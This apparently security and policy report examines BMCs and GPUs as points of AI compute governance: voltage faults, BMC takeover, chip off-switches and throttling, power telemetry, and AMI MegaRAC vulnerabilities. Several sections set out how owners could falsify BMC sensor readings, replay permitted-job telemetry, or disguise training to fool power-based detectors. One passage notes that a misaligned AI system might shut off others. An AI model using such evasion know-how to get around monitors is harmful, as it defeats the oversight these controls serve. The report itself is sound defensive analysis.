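### Why voltage matters to a GPU's security checks

A digital circuit has to finish each step before the next tick of its clock. Chen and Oswald's Xeon processor ran at 2 GHz, which leaves half a nanosecond between ticks. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages, and if a result arrives late, the circuit stores a wrong value. On the Xeon, multiplication errors began at 0.845 V.

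Most such errors crash the program or corrupt its output, but an error during a security check can help an attacker. The chip stores the result of a firmware signature check as a few bits, and a fault at the right moment could change a fail to a pass, even if the attacker has neither the maker's private key nor a bug in the code to exploit. A GPU repeats its firmware check every time it starts, so an attacker who controlled both its voltage and its resets could try again after each failure.

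An owner under export controls would have more reason to lower the voltage than to raise it, because lowering it might defeat a usage limit without destroying the GPU. An intruder who wanted to sabotage the chips could raise the voltage to destroy them.

There is little evidence that either attack would work on a data-centre GPU. Chen and Oswald tested only server processors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) lists voltage faults among the attacks that a governed AI chip should withstand, but does not report a successful one on a GPU. For such an attack to work on an eight-GPU server, two conditions would have to hold. The regulators would have to accept voltage commands from the HMC or another controller on the GPU board, and the BMC would have to be able to send those commands through that controller or take it over. The draft specification by Blocker and colleagues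 does not require voltage control. The Hopper flaw that let a BMC administrator take over the HMC makes the second condition more plausible, though the flaw's published description does not mention voltage.

Chen and Oswald also describe a risk from plug-in cards, including graphics cards. These cards can share the management bus, so one with compromised firmware might change the processor's voltage. On the X11SSL-CF, a jumper keeps the cards off this bus by default.

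### The endless shutdown

Stopping a server takes much less skill than disturbing its voltage. *BMC&C*, a 2023 post from the firmware-security company Eclypsium, describes how an intruder could take over a BMC through flaws in AMI's MegaRAC software. The intruder could then lock administrators out of the BMC and program it to shut the host down every few seconds. Administrators normally use the BMC to rescue a failed server, so they would lose their usual means of repair.

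The victim may not recognise this as an attack, because a server that keeps switching off seems to have faulty hardware. Even after finding altered firmware on the BMC, administrators may need special tools or a soldering iron to remove it. Unplugging the management cable does not always help, because an intruder on the host can reach the BMC from inside the server.

The attack can spread because a BMC usually shares its network with other BMCs. Data centres tend to buy many servers of the same model, so a flaw in one BMC probably exists in its neighbours. According to Eclypsium, the intruder could use one compromised BMC to send the restart command to every vulnerable BMC on the same segment of the management network. A firewall around the whole management network would not stop this traffic, because the traffic stays inside it. The intruder would still need a flaw in the other BMCs or a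 password that works on them.

This scenario comes from Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks and had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting these flaws. But each step uses an ordinary BMC function, and large training runs would make the attack easier. Thousands of GPUs often train one model in sync, so a single failed server can halt the others until the operator replaces it or restarts from a checkpoint. An intruder could delay a training run by repeatedly shutting down a few servers, which would be easier to mistake for bad hardware than a failure of the whole building would be.

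### Proposals to slow or stop AI chips

Some researchers want governments to have similar powers over AI hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls for work on an "Off Switch" for AI development and asks whether a US president could halt it tomorrow. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, a method Ansari rates as deployable now. However, customers can move to a provider in another country, and suspension does not affect companies that own their servers. Remote disablement would let enforcement continue after a chip leaves the seller's possession.

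Petrie proposes to build the off-switch into the chip. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the authority that grants licences.
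3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none remains.

The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. An attacker would also find it hard to defeat the blocks by changing the voltage, since this would have to cause the right fault in thousands of separate circuits. The blocks could vary the timing of their checks and cancel the allowance when they detect interference. They need only the authority's public key, so a faulty calculation would not expose a signing key the way one did in PMFault.

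Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. The main drawback is delay, because chips take years to design and manufacture, and new ones take longer still to replace those already in use.

Stopping a chip completely can be too blunt when nobody is sure how dangerous an AI system is. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (July 2026) proposed slowing the chip by degrees. They tested ten controls on a simulated NVIDIA A100 and recommended four. Three restrict the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's cores share, by reducing its usable size, delaying its replies or limiting how many it sends. The fourth limits access to the smaller memory inside each core.

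Cutting the cache's usable size to an eighth reduced a language model's performance by 80% while it processed a prompt, but barely affected it while it generated its answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced performance by 80% in that second phase. These controls generally slowed six programs unrelated to language models much less, whereas switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

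The chip can change level in one clock cycle, and performance settles after 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which looks like a unit error.

These results come from simulations of models answering prompts, so they do not show how much the controls would slow training. Ma and colleagues also leave open who decides to slow the chip. They suggest that a trusted authority could issue the order with a cryptographic signature, which would stop a BMC from forging it. But if the order travelled through the BMC, the BMC could discard it and the chip would continue at full speed. An expiring licence avoids this problem, and a designer could make the slow setting the default and require a fresh licence for full speed.

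### Enforcement through the BMC

The BMC offers a quicker route, because the servers in today's data centres already have one. It requires no new chips, works with any manufacturer's GPUs, and can be used even if the operators no longer trust the software on the host. A company could prepare now to use the BMC to stop its own AI system in an emergency, provided the system could not reach the BMC through the host.

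A power cap would be a milder measure. Suppose that a server has eight H200s, each drawing its full 700 W, or 5,600 W in total. An authority orders a 30% reduction, and the BMC limits each GPU to 490 W, or 3,920 W in total. Colangelo and colleagues measured the effect of caps between 200 W and 700 W on servers of this kind. For each cap they compared the share of power saved with the share of training speed lost:

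ratio = (1 − *P*/*P*max) / (1 − *T*/*T*max)

Here *P* is the GPUs' power and *T* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) they process per second. For the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the ratio averaged over the caps ranged from 1.17 to 1.51 on eight GPUs. A 30% power cut would therefore reduce training speed by about 20% (0.30 / 1.51) to 26% (0.30 / 1.17). A run planned for 30 days would take 37 to 40 days, unless the owner added 25% to 34% more servers.

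This is an approximation. The ratio rose for most jobs when the researchers excluded the 300 W and 400 W caps, so a moderate cut may slow jobs a little less than the average implies. The researchers set the caps from the host, so a cap set by the BMC should have the same effect only if the GPU enforces it the same way.

The type of work makes a larger difference. In one of their experiments, which fine-tuned a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the ratio was 2.67, so a 30% power cut would reduce speed by only about 11%. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested a single reasoning request on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and found no loss of speed at caps of 400 W to 600 W, but a 3.1-fold drop at 300 W. A regulator who fixed a limit in watts would therefore need to know the workload to predict the slowdown.

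The limit would also have to specify whether it applies to the whole server or only its GPUs. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of the H100 and H200, notes that the two would give different results. If the rest of the example server drew a constant 2,000 W, a 30% cut to the whole machine would reduce GPU power by 2,280 W, or 41%. At the same ratios, this would reduce training speed by 27% to 35%.

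The main objection to enforcement through the BMC is that the owner controls it. An owner who disagreed with an order could change the password, disconnect the management port or raise the power cap again. The BMC also has to receive a command before it acts, so an owner can keep the GPUs running by blocking the command. I expect BMC shut-off to be useful inside companies that want it and for cloud providers acting against their customers, but not against an unwilling owner unless inspectors controlled the BMC and its network connection.

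Giving an outside authority that control would create a target for sabotage. Anyone who stole the authority's credentials could shut down every server they covered, much as in Eclypsium's scenario but without needing a flaw in each BMC. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists this problem among its open questions, including the possibility that a misaligned AI system might shut off others.

Off-switches inside chips carry a related risk. Petrie warns that the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed all the keys for signing licences. He recommends keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that chips can keep running through a short interruption. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, to guard against stolen keys.

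## How the controller reads and reports sensors

Anyone who limits the use of AI chips also has to check that owners comply. The BMC's sensor readings could help, but the chip normally doesn't sign them, so a verifier who gets them from the BMC has to trust the BMC.

### What the BMC can read

On the DGX H100, NVIDIA provides one report for the GPU tray's sensors and a separate list for the rest of the machine. According to NVIDIA, the newer DGX B300 also lets an administrator look up each GPU's power limit. OpenBMC's code for NVIDIA hardware reads a GPU's power, energy, temperature and voltage, along with error and traffic counts from the network adapters. Some BMCs also record that somebody has opened the case. CryptoLabs' *IPMI Monitor*, the documentation for a third-party monitoring tool, lists such events for the DGX A100.

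| Reading | What it covers | What a verifier could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | GPUs, processors, memory, incoming air | Whether the chips are working hard |
| Power and energy | Each GPU, the power supplies | Roughly how much work the chips have done |
| Fan speed | The server's fans | How much heat the server has to remove |
| Inventory | GPUs, adapters, drives, firmware versions | Whether the hardware matches what the owner declared |
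| Error and traffic counts | Internal links, network ports | Whether servers are exchanging data, as they do in a large training run |
| Chassis intrusion | Opening of the case | Possible physical tampering |

The event log is weak evidence of tampering because the owner controls its settings. One of NVIDIA's examples for the DGX H100 makes the machine stop recording events once the log is full. If somebody opened the case after that, the log would not show it.

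How often the verifier receives a reading depends on the vendor and the administrator. A dashboard can request readings at any time, or the BMC can send them. HPE's *The Redfish® telemetry service* explains that a BMC can produce reports periodically and store them, send them elsewhere, or both. Intervals typically range from seconds to minutes, but the GPU's own counters update tens of times a second, so most of the detail never reaches the dashboard.

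### From sensor to dashboard

A power reading from one GPU on an eight-GPU board takes this path:

1. A sensor beside the GPU measures the current, and the GPU's firmware converts the measurement to watts.
2. The GPU sends the number in an MCTP message to the HMC, which passes it to the BMC.
3. A program on the BMC publishes the number on D-Bus, a channel through which programs on a Linux system exchange data.
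4. The BMC's web server copies the number into a Redfish record.
5. The dashboard fetches the record over the management network.

Software on the BMC handles the number in the third and fourth steps and can change it in either step. Lenovo's *GET* page for GPU measurements defines the Redfish power value as equal to the BMC's sensor reading.

Encrypting the connection in the fifth step protects the reading between the BMC and the dashboard, but it doesn't help if the BMC has already changed the number. To rule that out, the GPU would have to sign the reading before sending it in the second step. If the HMC signed it instead, the verifier would have to trust the HMC. GPUs can already sign statements about their firmware through SPDM, but they send sensor readings unsigned.

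### Inferring the work from power

Regulators are interested in power readings because training a model draws power differently from running a finished one (inference). In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres where these shared peaks left operators about 3% spare power capacity during training, compared with 21% during inference.

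In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect AI training from a GPU's built-in counters. They recorded nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on disguises left out of its training data. It detected 43% to 87% of the hardest ones, which they had designed using knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

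These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer who controls neither the host nor the BMC. When the owner is the suspect, Rahman and Tajdari require hardware that stops the owner from altering the counters or substituting other data. They read the counters through the host, but readings from the BMC would need the same protection. Otherwise the owner could record the readings from a permitted job and have the BMC report them during a forbidden one.

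Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own current probe around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered. It detected three of four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with LoRA, a form of training that updates only a small set of weights, and the classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power as the weights update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

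Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training, so a new disguise may get past them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that differed from that recording. In 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe that the verifier controls, the method found all 188 test episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Its weakness is that the reference recording must contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the method missed one form of hidden training entirely and still raised no alarm on permitted work. An inspector who made the recording on the owner's machine would have to be sure what the machine was running at the time.

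One meter on a building's power supply would be simpler than a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this approach on simulated data. With a trusted meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train a model equally well. A BMC that sent a report every few seconds would be too slow for this method even if its readings were genuine.

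Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The later studies give some figures, but the two that used a physical probe each tested only one GPU, and the study of building-level detection did not use a real building. Other workloads that repeat regularly may set off the building-level detector.

### A BMC that reports half the power

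Suppose a server's eight GPUs draw 700 W each, or 5,600 W in total, but the BMC reports 2,800 W. The rest of the server draws 2,000 W, and the power supplies deliver 95% of the power they take in.

True supply power = (5,600 + 2,000) / 0.95 = 8,000 W

Supply power implied by the report = (2,800 + 2,000) / 0.95 ≈ 5,053 W

An independent meter on the server's supply reads 8,000 W, which is 2,947 W more than the report can account for. The verifier knows the report is wrong, although a faulty sensor could produce the same gap.

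The owner could instead make the BMC attribute the missing 2,800 W to processors and fans. The total would then match the meter, which measures the whole server's power and cannot check how the BMC divides it. But the processors and fans would appear to draw 4,800 W. In a sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a server has a maximum of 10,200 W and a GPU limit of 5,600 W, which leaves 4,600 W for everything else. Against a limit like that, 4,800 W would look suspicious, but shifting only a few hundred watts would not.

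Measurement error also hides small differences. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a 5% tolerance for the energy counter on NVIDIA's A100 because NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for it. The table applies that tolerance to the GPUs in the example and uses illustrative values for the other errors.

| Source of error | Tolerance | Effect on the comparison |
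|---|---|---|
| GPU power readings | 5% of 5,600 W | 280 W |
| Power of the rest of the server | 10% of 2,000 W | 200 W |
| Power supply efficiency | 1 percentage point, at 8,000 W | 80 W |
| Independent meter | 1% of its reading, after supply losses | 76 W |

In the worst case these errors add up to 636 W, which is 11% of the GPUs' power and nearly the draw of one GPU. A verifier would have to tolerate a gap that large to be sure of never accusing an honest owner. If the errors are independent, they usually cancel in part, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 361 W, or half the draw of one GPU.

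False reports are harder to detect when several servers share a meter. With four such servers behind one meter, the worst-case tolerance is 2,544 W, so a false report of 2,800 W from one of them would barely be detectable. With five, the tolerance is 3,180 W, and the same false report would go undetected. Separate meters on many servers make a consistent shortfall easier to detect, because random errors average out.

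### Three remedies

The GPU could sign its readings. Rahman and Tajdari propose a protected path from the counters, signatures that include a fresh number from the verifier to prevent replay, and a start-up check on the monitoring software. One signature could cover a minute of readings, so signing would take little computation. The larger burden is engineering work that only the chip maker can do, followed by a firmware update that owners may decline to install. Even then, the BMC could withhold the signed readings, or the owner could tamper with the sensor. GPU boards commonly calculate current from the voltage across a small resistor, and an owner who altered that part could make a GPU sign a reading of 350 W while it drew 700 W.

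A meter that the verifier owns works with any chip and doesn't depend on the chip maker. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a probe on the GPU's supply requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Inspectors would also have to seal the meter and trace the wiring, since the GPUs' owner could power some of them through a cable that bypasses the meter.

Even a perfect meter measures energy, and the same energy can pay for very different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss, assuming that the declared work really ran. They expressed the hidden work as a fraction *β* of what the machine could do in the declared number format. If the declared work uses a share *h* of that capacity, *β* cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

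Energy limit = *h* × (*r*high − *r*low) / *r*hidden + *b*

Capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *r*high is the most energy that a declared operation might use, *r*low is the least, and *r*hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation might use. *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power, and *γ* is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one. On an A100 with 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the three energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, *b* was about 0.26 and *γ* was 2. At *h* = 0.42, both limits are about 1.16. In this worst case, the meter could miss more operations than the whole machine could perform in the declared format.

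Real schedules may not be able to reach that bound, since the bound combines the values most favourable to the cheater for every quantity. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. They reduced the bound to 0.059 only by adding several restrictions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. Power seems to be better evidence of what kind of work a GPU is doing than of how much, which makes it a poor substitute for compute metering.

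The cheapest remedy is to check the BMC's reports against measurements that data centres already collect. Almost all of a server's power becomes heat. If the air passing through the example server warms by 15°C at the true 8,000 W, the same airflow would warm by only about 9.5°C at the 5,053 W implied by the report. An independent thermometer would reveal the difference, provided that the verifier also knew the airflow. If the BMC supplied the fan speeds, it could report slower fans to account for the extra warming. Network switches also count the data a server exchanges with others. Heavy traffic to a server that reports little GPU power would need an explanation, although a job that fits inside one server sends little traffic through a switch.

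For its DGX GB200 racks, NVIDIA lists separate measurements for electrical circuits, power shelves, cooling units, GPU links and GPUs. An intruder who controlled one BMC could not easily falsify all of them, but the owner could, because the owner runs the equipment that collects them.

Comparisons also take staff time, because many mismatches have harmless causes, such as a power cap that lowers a GPU's draw or a failed sensor. In an advisory for its ProLiant XD685 server, HPE warned that the BMC did not report GPU temperatures correctly and told customers to read them with NVIDIA's software on the host instead. Consistency checks are most useful to an owner looking for an intruder, because a verifier who distrusts the owner needs at least one measurement that the owner cannot change.

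## AMI MegaRAC: flaws in the controller's login

An intruder normally needs an administrator's password before using a BMC to install firmware, cut the power or falsify sensor readings. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers found several flaws in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI sells to server makers, that let an intruder bypass the password. One of them, CVE-2024-54085, has the highest possible severity score, and the US government lists it as used by attackers. No public account identifies the attackers or their victims.

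### One codebase, many server makers

AMI writes the core of MegaRAC, and each server maker adapts it to its own boards. Eclypsium, which found many of the flaws, listed 17 companies known to have used the software, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte, Asus, Huawei and NVIDIA. A company on the list may use MegaRAC in only some of its servers. Dell and HPE, for example, also make their own controller software, and Inspur said the flaws published in 2022 did not affect it. Eclypsium's estimates of the total range from hundreds of thousands of servers to millions, but neither figure is based on a count.

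A flaw in AMI's code can therefore appear in many brands of server at once, but AMI cannot repair those servers directly. It sends a fix to the server makers, who each have to merge it into their own version and publish an update. The owner then has to take the server out of service to install it. In *Vulnerabilities in American Megatrends, Inc. MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller software*, its warning about the 2022 flaws, Singapore's cyber security agency told administrators to watch their own manufacturer's website for updates.

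This can take a long time. NVIDIA planned to release its fix for the 2022 flaws in May 2023, about five months after Eclypsium published the first of them. Two years after that, the server maker Eviden was still revising its bulletin, *AMI MegaRAC BMC multiple vulnerabilities* (2025). By June 2025, the bulletin had reached version 2.14 and covered at least 30 flaws.

Some fixes are delayed before AMI releases them, because MegaRAC includes software written by others. Eclypsium found that the version it tested contained an outdated copy of a library called qDecoder, which lacked a fix the library's developers had made in June 2022.

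A regulator could not treat an unpatched BMC as a sign of bad faith, because the server's maker may not have released the patch yet. An owner who wanted to keep a known flaw could use the same excuse for months.

### The 2022 disclosures

In August 2022, Eclypsium learned that AMI's source code was on a website where criminals had published files stolen in a ransomware attack. According to Eclypsium, the victim was Gigabyte, one of AMI's customers, and the files had been available for more than a year. Eclypsium's researchers thought attackers might be studying the code too, so they searched it for flaws. They concentrated on Redfish because an attacker can reach it over a network, and they reported what they found to AMI.

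Eclypsium published three flaws in December 2022 and held back two more until January 2023 to give AMI time to fix them. The table also includes the flaws Eclypsium published later.

| Published | Flaw | What an attacker needs first | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Redfish runs commands hidden in a request | Any BMC account, even with minimal rights | 9.9 |
| December 2022 | A built-in account has a default password | Network access to a BMC with this account enabled | 8.3 |
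| December 2022 | The password-reset function reveals which usernames exist | Network access | 7.5 |
| January 2023 | An attacker can take over another user's password reset | A username and the time of the reset | 8.3 |
| January 2023 | The BMC protects stored passwords weakly | A copy of the stored passwords | 5.3 |
| July 2023 | A remote caller can pose as the host | Network access, if the BMC lets the host in without a password | 9.1 |
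| July 2023 | The host can load new code onto the BMC | Control of the host, and sometimes a BMC password | 8.2 |
| March 2025 | A remote caller can again pose as the host | Network access | 10.0 |

The first two flaws gave an attacker root access, which is unlimited control of the BMC's Linux system and more than an administrator's account allows. The researchers found online references to the default password from as early as 2014.

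### Posing as the host

The host can send Redfish commands to the BMC over a network link inside the server, and MegaRAC has a setting that lets it do this without a password. To distinguish the host from other senders, the BMC relied on information in the request itself, which the sender could change. A caller elsewhere on the network could therefore pose as the host and send commands without a password.

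This was the first of the two flaws that Eclypsium published in July 2023. The second involved a tool that let AMI's developers add code to the Redfish service while it was running. Ordinary users should never have had access to this tool, but it was on by default and accepted code from the host. The added code ran as root.

The first flaw let an outsider use Redfish commands, including the one that creates an account. The second normally required control of the host. Together they let an outsider with no password run any program on the BMC, and Eclypsium rated the combination's severity at 10. If the BMC required a password from the host, an attacker would have needed to steal a login first, but one for an account with the fewest rights would have been enough.

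The second flaw would have been more useful to an owner under export controls. The owner already has the BMC's password and controls the host, so they gain nothing by posing as the host. Root access would be new, and would let them alter the program that publishes sensor readings.

A safer BMC would identify the host by the physical connection a request arrives on, which a sender elsewhere cannot fake. It could also require a password from the host, so an outsider would gain nothing by posing as the host. Requiring a password would be less convenient for software on the host that configures the BMC.

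Other products trust the host in a similar way. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, describes how a program with root access on the host can manage HPE's iLO 4 controller without a BMC password. Such a program can also send IPMI commands to OpenBMC without a password. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole servers disable this channel because a customer could otherwise take control of the BMC.

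### CVE-2024-54085

AMI's patch fixed the 2023 flaw, but Eclypsium then found another way to pose as the host, which it described in March 2025 in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. The researchers did not know then whether the first fix had been incomplete or a change elsewhere in the software had reopened the problem. An attacker could use the new flaw to create an administrator account and then log in normally.

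Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in three products, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. It tested two firmware versions of HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server, on a physical machine. It tested the XD670's latest firmware and an Asus server's firmware only in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. It read the code of an ASRock Rack product without running it. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* adds Lenovo to the confirmed makers, and NVD lists nine NetApp products.

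The score of 10.0 applies to a BMC that an attacker can reach from the internet. For a BMC reachable only from a neighbouring network, Eclypsium calculated 9.6 under version 3 of the scoring system and 9.4 under version 4. The difference is small because an attacker on that network still needs no password and no help from a user.

A search on Shodan, which catalogues devices connected to the internet, found roughly 1,000 exposed systems. Eclypsium described them as potentially vulnerable, so some may already have had the fix. Others may have been decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In Moore's 2026 scan for management devices of all brands, 22% of the 126,151 addresses that answered looked like decoys.

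Many more servers are probably at risk from an attacker already inside a company's network. Moore also examined a sample of 130,448 management devices on internal networks, nearly all of them BMCs. When Moore's own new findings are included, an attacker could have broken into 29% of them without a password, compared with 23% of the devices on the public internet. These figures cover many brands, so they do not measure how common the MegaRAC flaw is.

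A week before AMI disclosed CVE-2024-54085, NVIDIA disclosed the Hopper flaw that gives a BMC administrator control of the HMC, the component that passes firmware to the GPUs. On a server with both flaws, an intruder without a password could use CVE-2024-54085 to gain administrator access, then use the Hopper flaw to take control of the HMC. Neither company's disclosure describes this combination. The GPUs would still check NVIDIA's signature before running any firmware they received.

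### NVIDIA's study of the same software

The best independent evidence about MegaRAC comes from NVIDIA's offensive security team, which presented its findings at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023. According to DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023), the team came across the flaws while examining one of NVIDIA's own products. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. The team did this by reverse-engineering the firmware, without the source code, so attackers would not have needed the Gigabyte leak either.

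The team found two ways to get past the login. The first began with a weakness in IPMI that has been public since 2013. Before a user logs in, the BMC sends a value calculated from the user's password. An attacker who knows a valid username can collect this value and test password guesses against it on another computer, where the BMC cannot detect or limit the attempts. MegaRAC made usernames easier to find because it took slightly longer to reject a name when the first letters were correct.

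The second way needed neither a username nor a password. The login code copied text from the user into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. Text that was too long overwrote the memory next to it, and an attacker could use carefully chosen text to make the processor run the attacker's instructions. The team built an exploit that did this during a login attempt.

Modern operating systems have several defences against this kind of attack, and the firmware lacked the ones the team looked for:

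- It did not stop the processor from running instructions stored in the part of memory called the stack, which is meant for temporary data.
- It did not place guard values on the stack to reveal that something had been overwritten.
- It loaded programs at predictable addresses, which told an attacker where to aim.
- It did not check that programs jumped only to legitimate destinations, or confine a program after an attacker had taken it over.

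Compiling AMI's firmware with these defences would make memory errors harder to exploit. It would not have prevented CVE-2024-54085, a separate problem in which the login code ran as written but misidentified the caller.

Some other flaws helped an attacker who had already logged in. The BMC encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them, and the team recovered the full list of users. Another function let a logged-in user read and change the memory of the program that handles IPMI. AMI confirms, in a description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2023-34341*, that a flaw like this could let an attacker run code.

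The team then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the host's start-up settings and open a command line on the host without any host password. NVIDIA stresses that the team also confirmed by testing that it could switch off Secure Boot through the host's firmware flash. Intruder reproduces AMI's description of a related flaw, in which an "unauthenticated host" could write to this flash and bypass Secure Boot's protections.

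NVIDIA's published account describes an attack that reaches the host, but not one on a GPU. AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA issued its own notices at the same time so that its customers would not have to wait for AMI's.

### Eclypsium's claims and the independent evidence

Eclypsium's warnings about MegaRAC go well beyond stolen passwords to altered firmware, destroyed processors and data centres that nobody can restart. Eclypsium sells protection and benefits when customers believe such warnings, so each one is worth checking against other sources. NVIDIA had less reason to exaggerate because it was describing software in its own products.

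| Consequence, according to Eclypsium | Evidence from others |
|---|---|
| Remote control of the server | NVIDIA gained control of both the BMC and the host |
| Changes to the host's firmware | NVIDIA changed firmware settings, including Secure Boot |
| Attacks on other BMCs nearby | The BMC runs Linux and has a network connection, but NVIDIA reports no such test |
| Endless forced shutdowns | These need only the BMC's normal power controls, but NVIDIA reports no such test |
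| Physical destruction of processors | Chen and Oswald destroyed two processors, but on Supermicro boards |

The first two claims are well supported, but the claim about physical damage is the weakest. Eclypsium based it in 2023 on Chen and Oswald's PMFault attack, which depended on how Supermicro had connected the voltage regulator on particular boards. A MegaRAC server would be vulnerable to this attack only if its maker had wired the board similarly. SecurityWeek repeated the claim in 2025 without reporting a new test.

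The government's descriptions are more cautious. CISA and NSA warned in 2023 that BMC firmware has access to all of a server's resources, which supports Eclypsium's general point. But NVD's entry for CVE-2024-54085 mentions only a possible loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, not destroyed hardware or endless shutdowns.

### Attacks on real systems

In March 2025, Eclypsium knew of no attacks using CVE-2024-54085. On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply a fix or stop using the affected products.

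By then AMI's patch was more than three months old, but server makers had been slow to pass it on, according to a Network World report from that June, *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*. Many owners may have had only those three weeks to install a fix that their manufacturer had just released or was still preparing.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes the flaw as the first in a BMC to enter the catalogue. In Eclypsium's transcript of its podcast, one of its staff says he downloaded the catalogue to check and was "pretty sure" of this. Moore, who works for a different company, also calls it the first.

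Attackers had targeted BMCs before. Moore's timeline includes break-ins through HPE's iLO in 2017 and 2018, and the JungleSec ransomware, which reached its victims through BMCs in 2018. In 2021, researchers described iLOBleed, a malicious program hidden in iLO firmware that repeatedly wiped servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. This is direct evidence that a compromised BMC can fake an update, although the firmware was HPE's and the update was for the BMC itself, not a GPU.

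Much less is known about the attacks on MegaRAC. CISA's listing establishes that the agency considered the flaw exploited, but it does not identify a victim, an attacker or a date. The public record has barely grown since:

- In June 2025, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a report by Ars Technica, found no public details of the attacks.
- A week after the listing, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* could cite only the listing itself as evidence of attacks.
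- GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 80% confidence that exploitation succeeded, but its source is CISA's catalogue, so this is not independent evidence. It lists the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown.
- CIRCL's *CVE-2024-54085* (2026), an entry from Luxembourg's computer security centre, also marks the flaw as exploited, this time on the basis of a private company's database. It too leaves the use in malware unknown.
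- Moore's presentation of August 2026 cites the CISA listing and adds no case of its own.

These sources do not describe how the attackers reached the BMCs or what they did afterwards. The flaw suggests how they got past the login, but they could have connected from the internet, from elsewhere on a company's network or from a compromised host.

Eclypsium told Ars Technica that the most likely culprits were espionage groups working for the Chinese government, and it named five. It reasoned that these groups had attacked firmware before or had kept long-term access to valuable targets. That makes them plausible suspects, but it doesn't connect them to these attacks. A criminal group could also have carried them out. Eclypsium itself wrote that an exploit is not difficult to create once someone has found the flaw in the firmware, which AMI does not encrypt.

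Eclypsium also argues in *A Historic First* that AI data centres are attractive targets, because training runs are expensive and depend on BMCs to manage thousands of servers. This is a reasonable prediction, and at least one GPU server, the XD670, had the flaw. But the post does not report an attack on an AI data centre.

The lack of detail could also make enforcement harder. Security software usually monitors the host's operating system, not the BMC, so a victim may never discover an intrusion. If inspectors found altered firmware on an owner's BMC, the owner could blame an unknown intruder who had used CVE-2024-54085, and the inspectors might have no evidence to disprove it.

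### New findings up to late 2026

AMI has published little about flaws in MegaRAC since the CISA listing. According to GCVE, the flaws that AMI published between September 2025 and mid-October 2026 all concern Aptio V, its firmware for starting the host. AMI numbers its security notices by year, and the first of 2026 did not appear until 8 September. AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports only one flaw, also in Aptio V.

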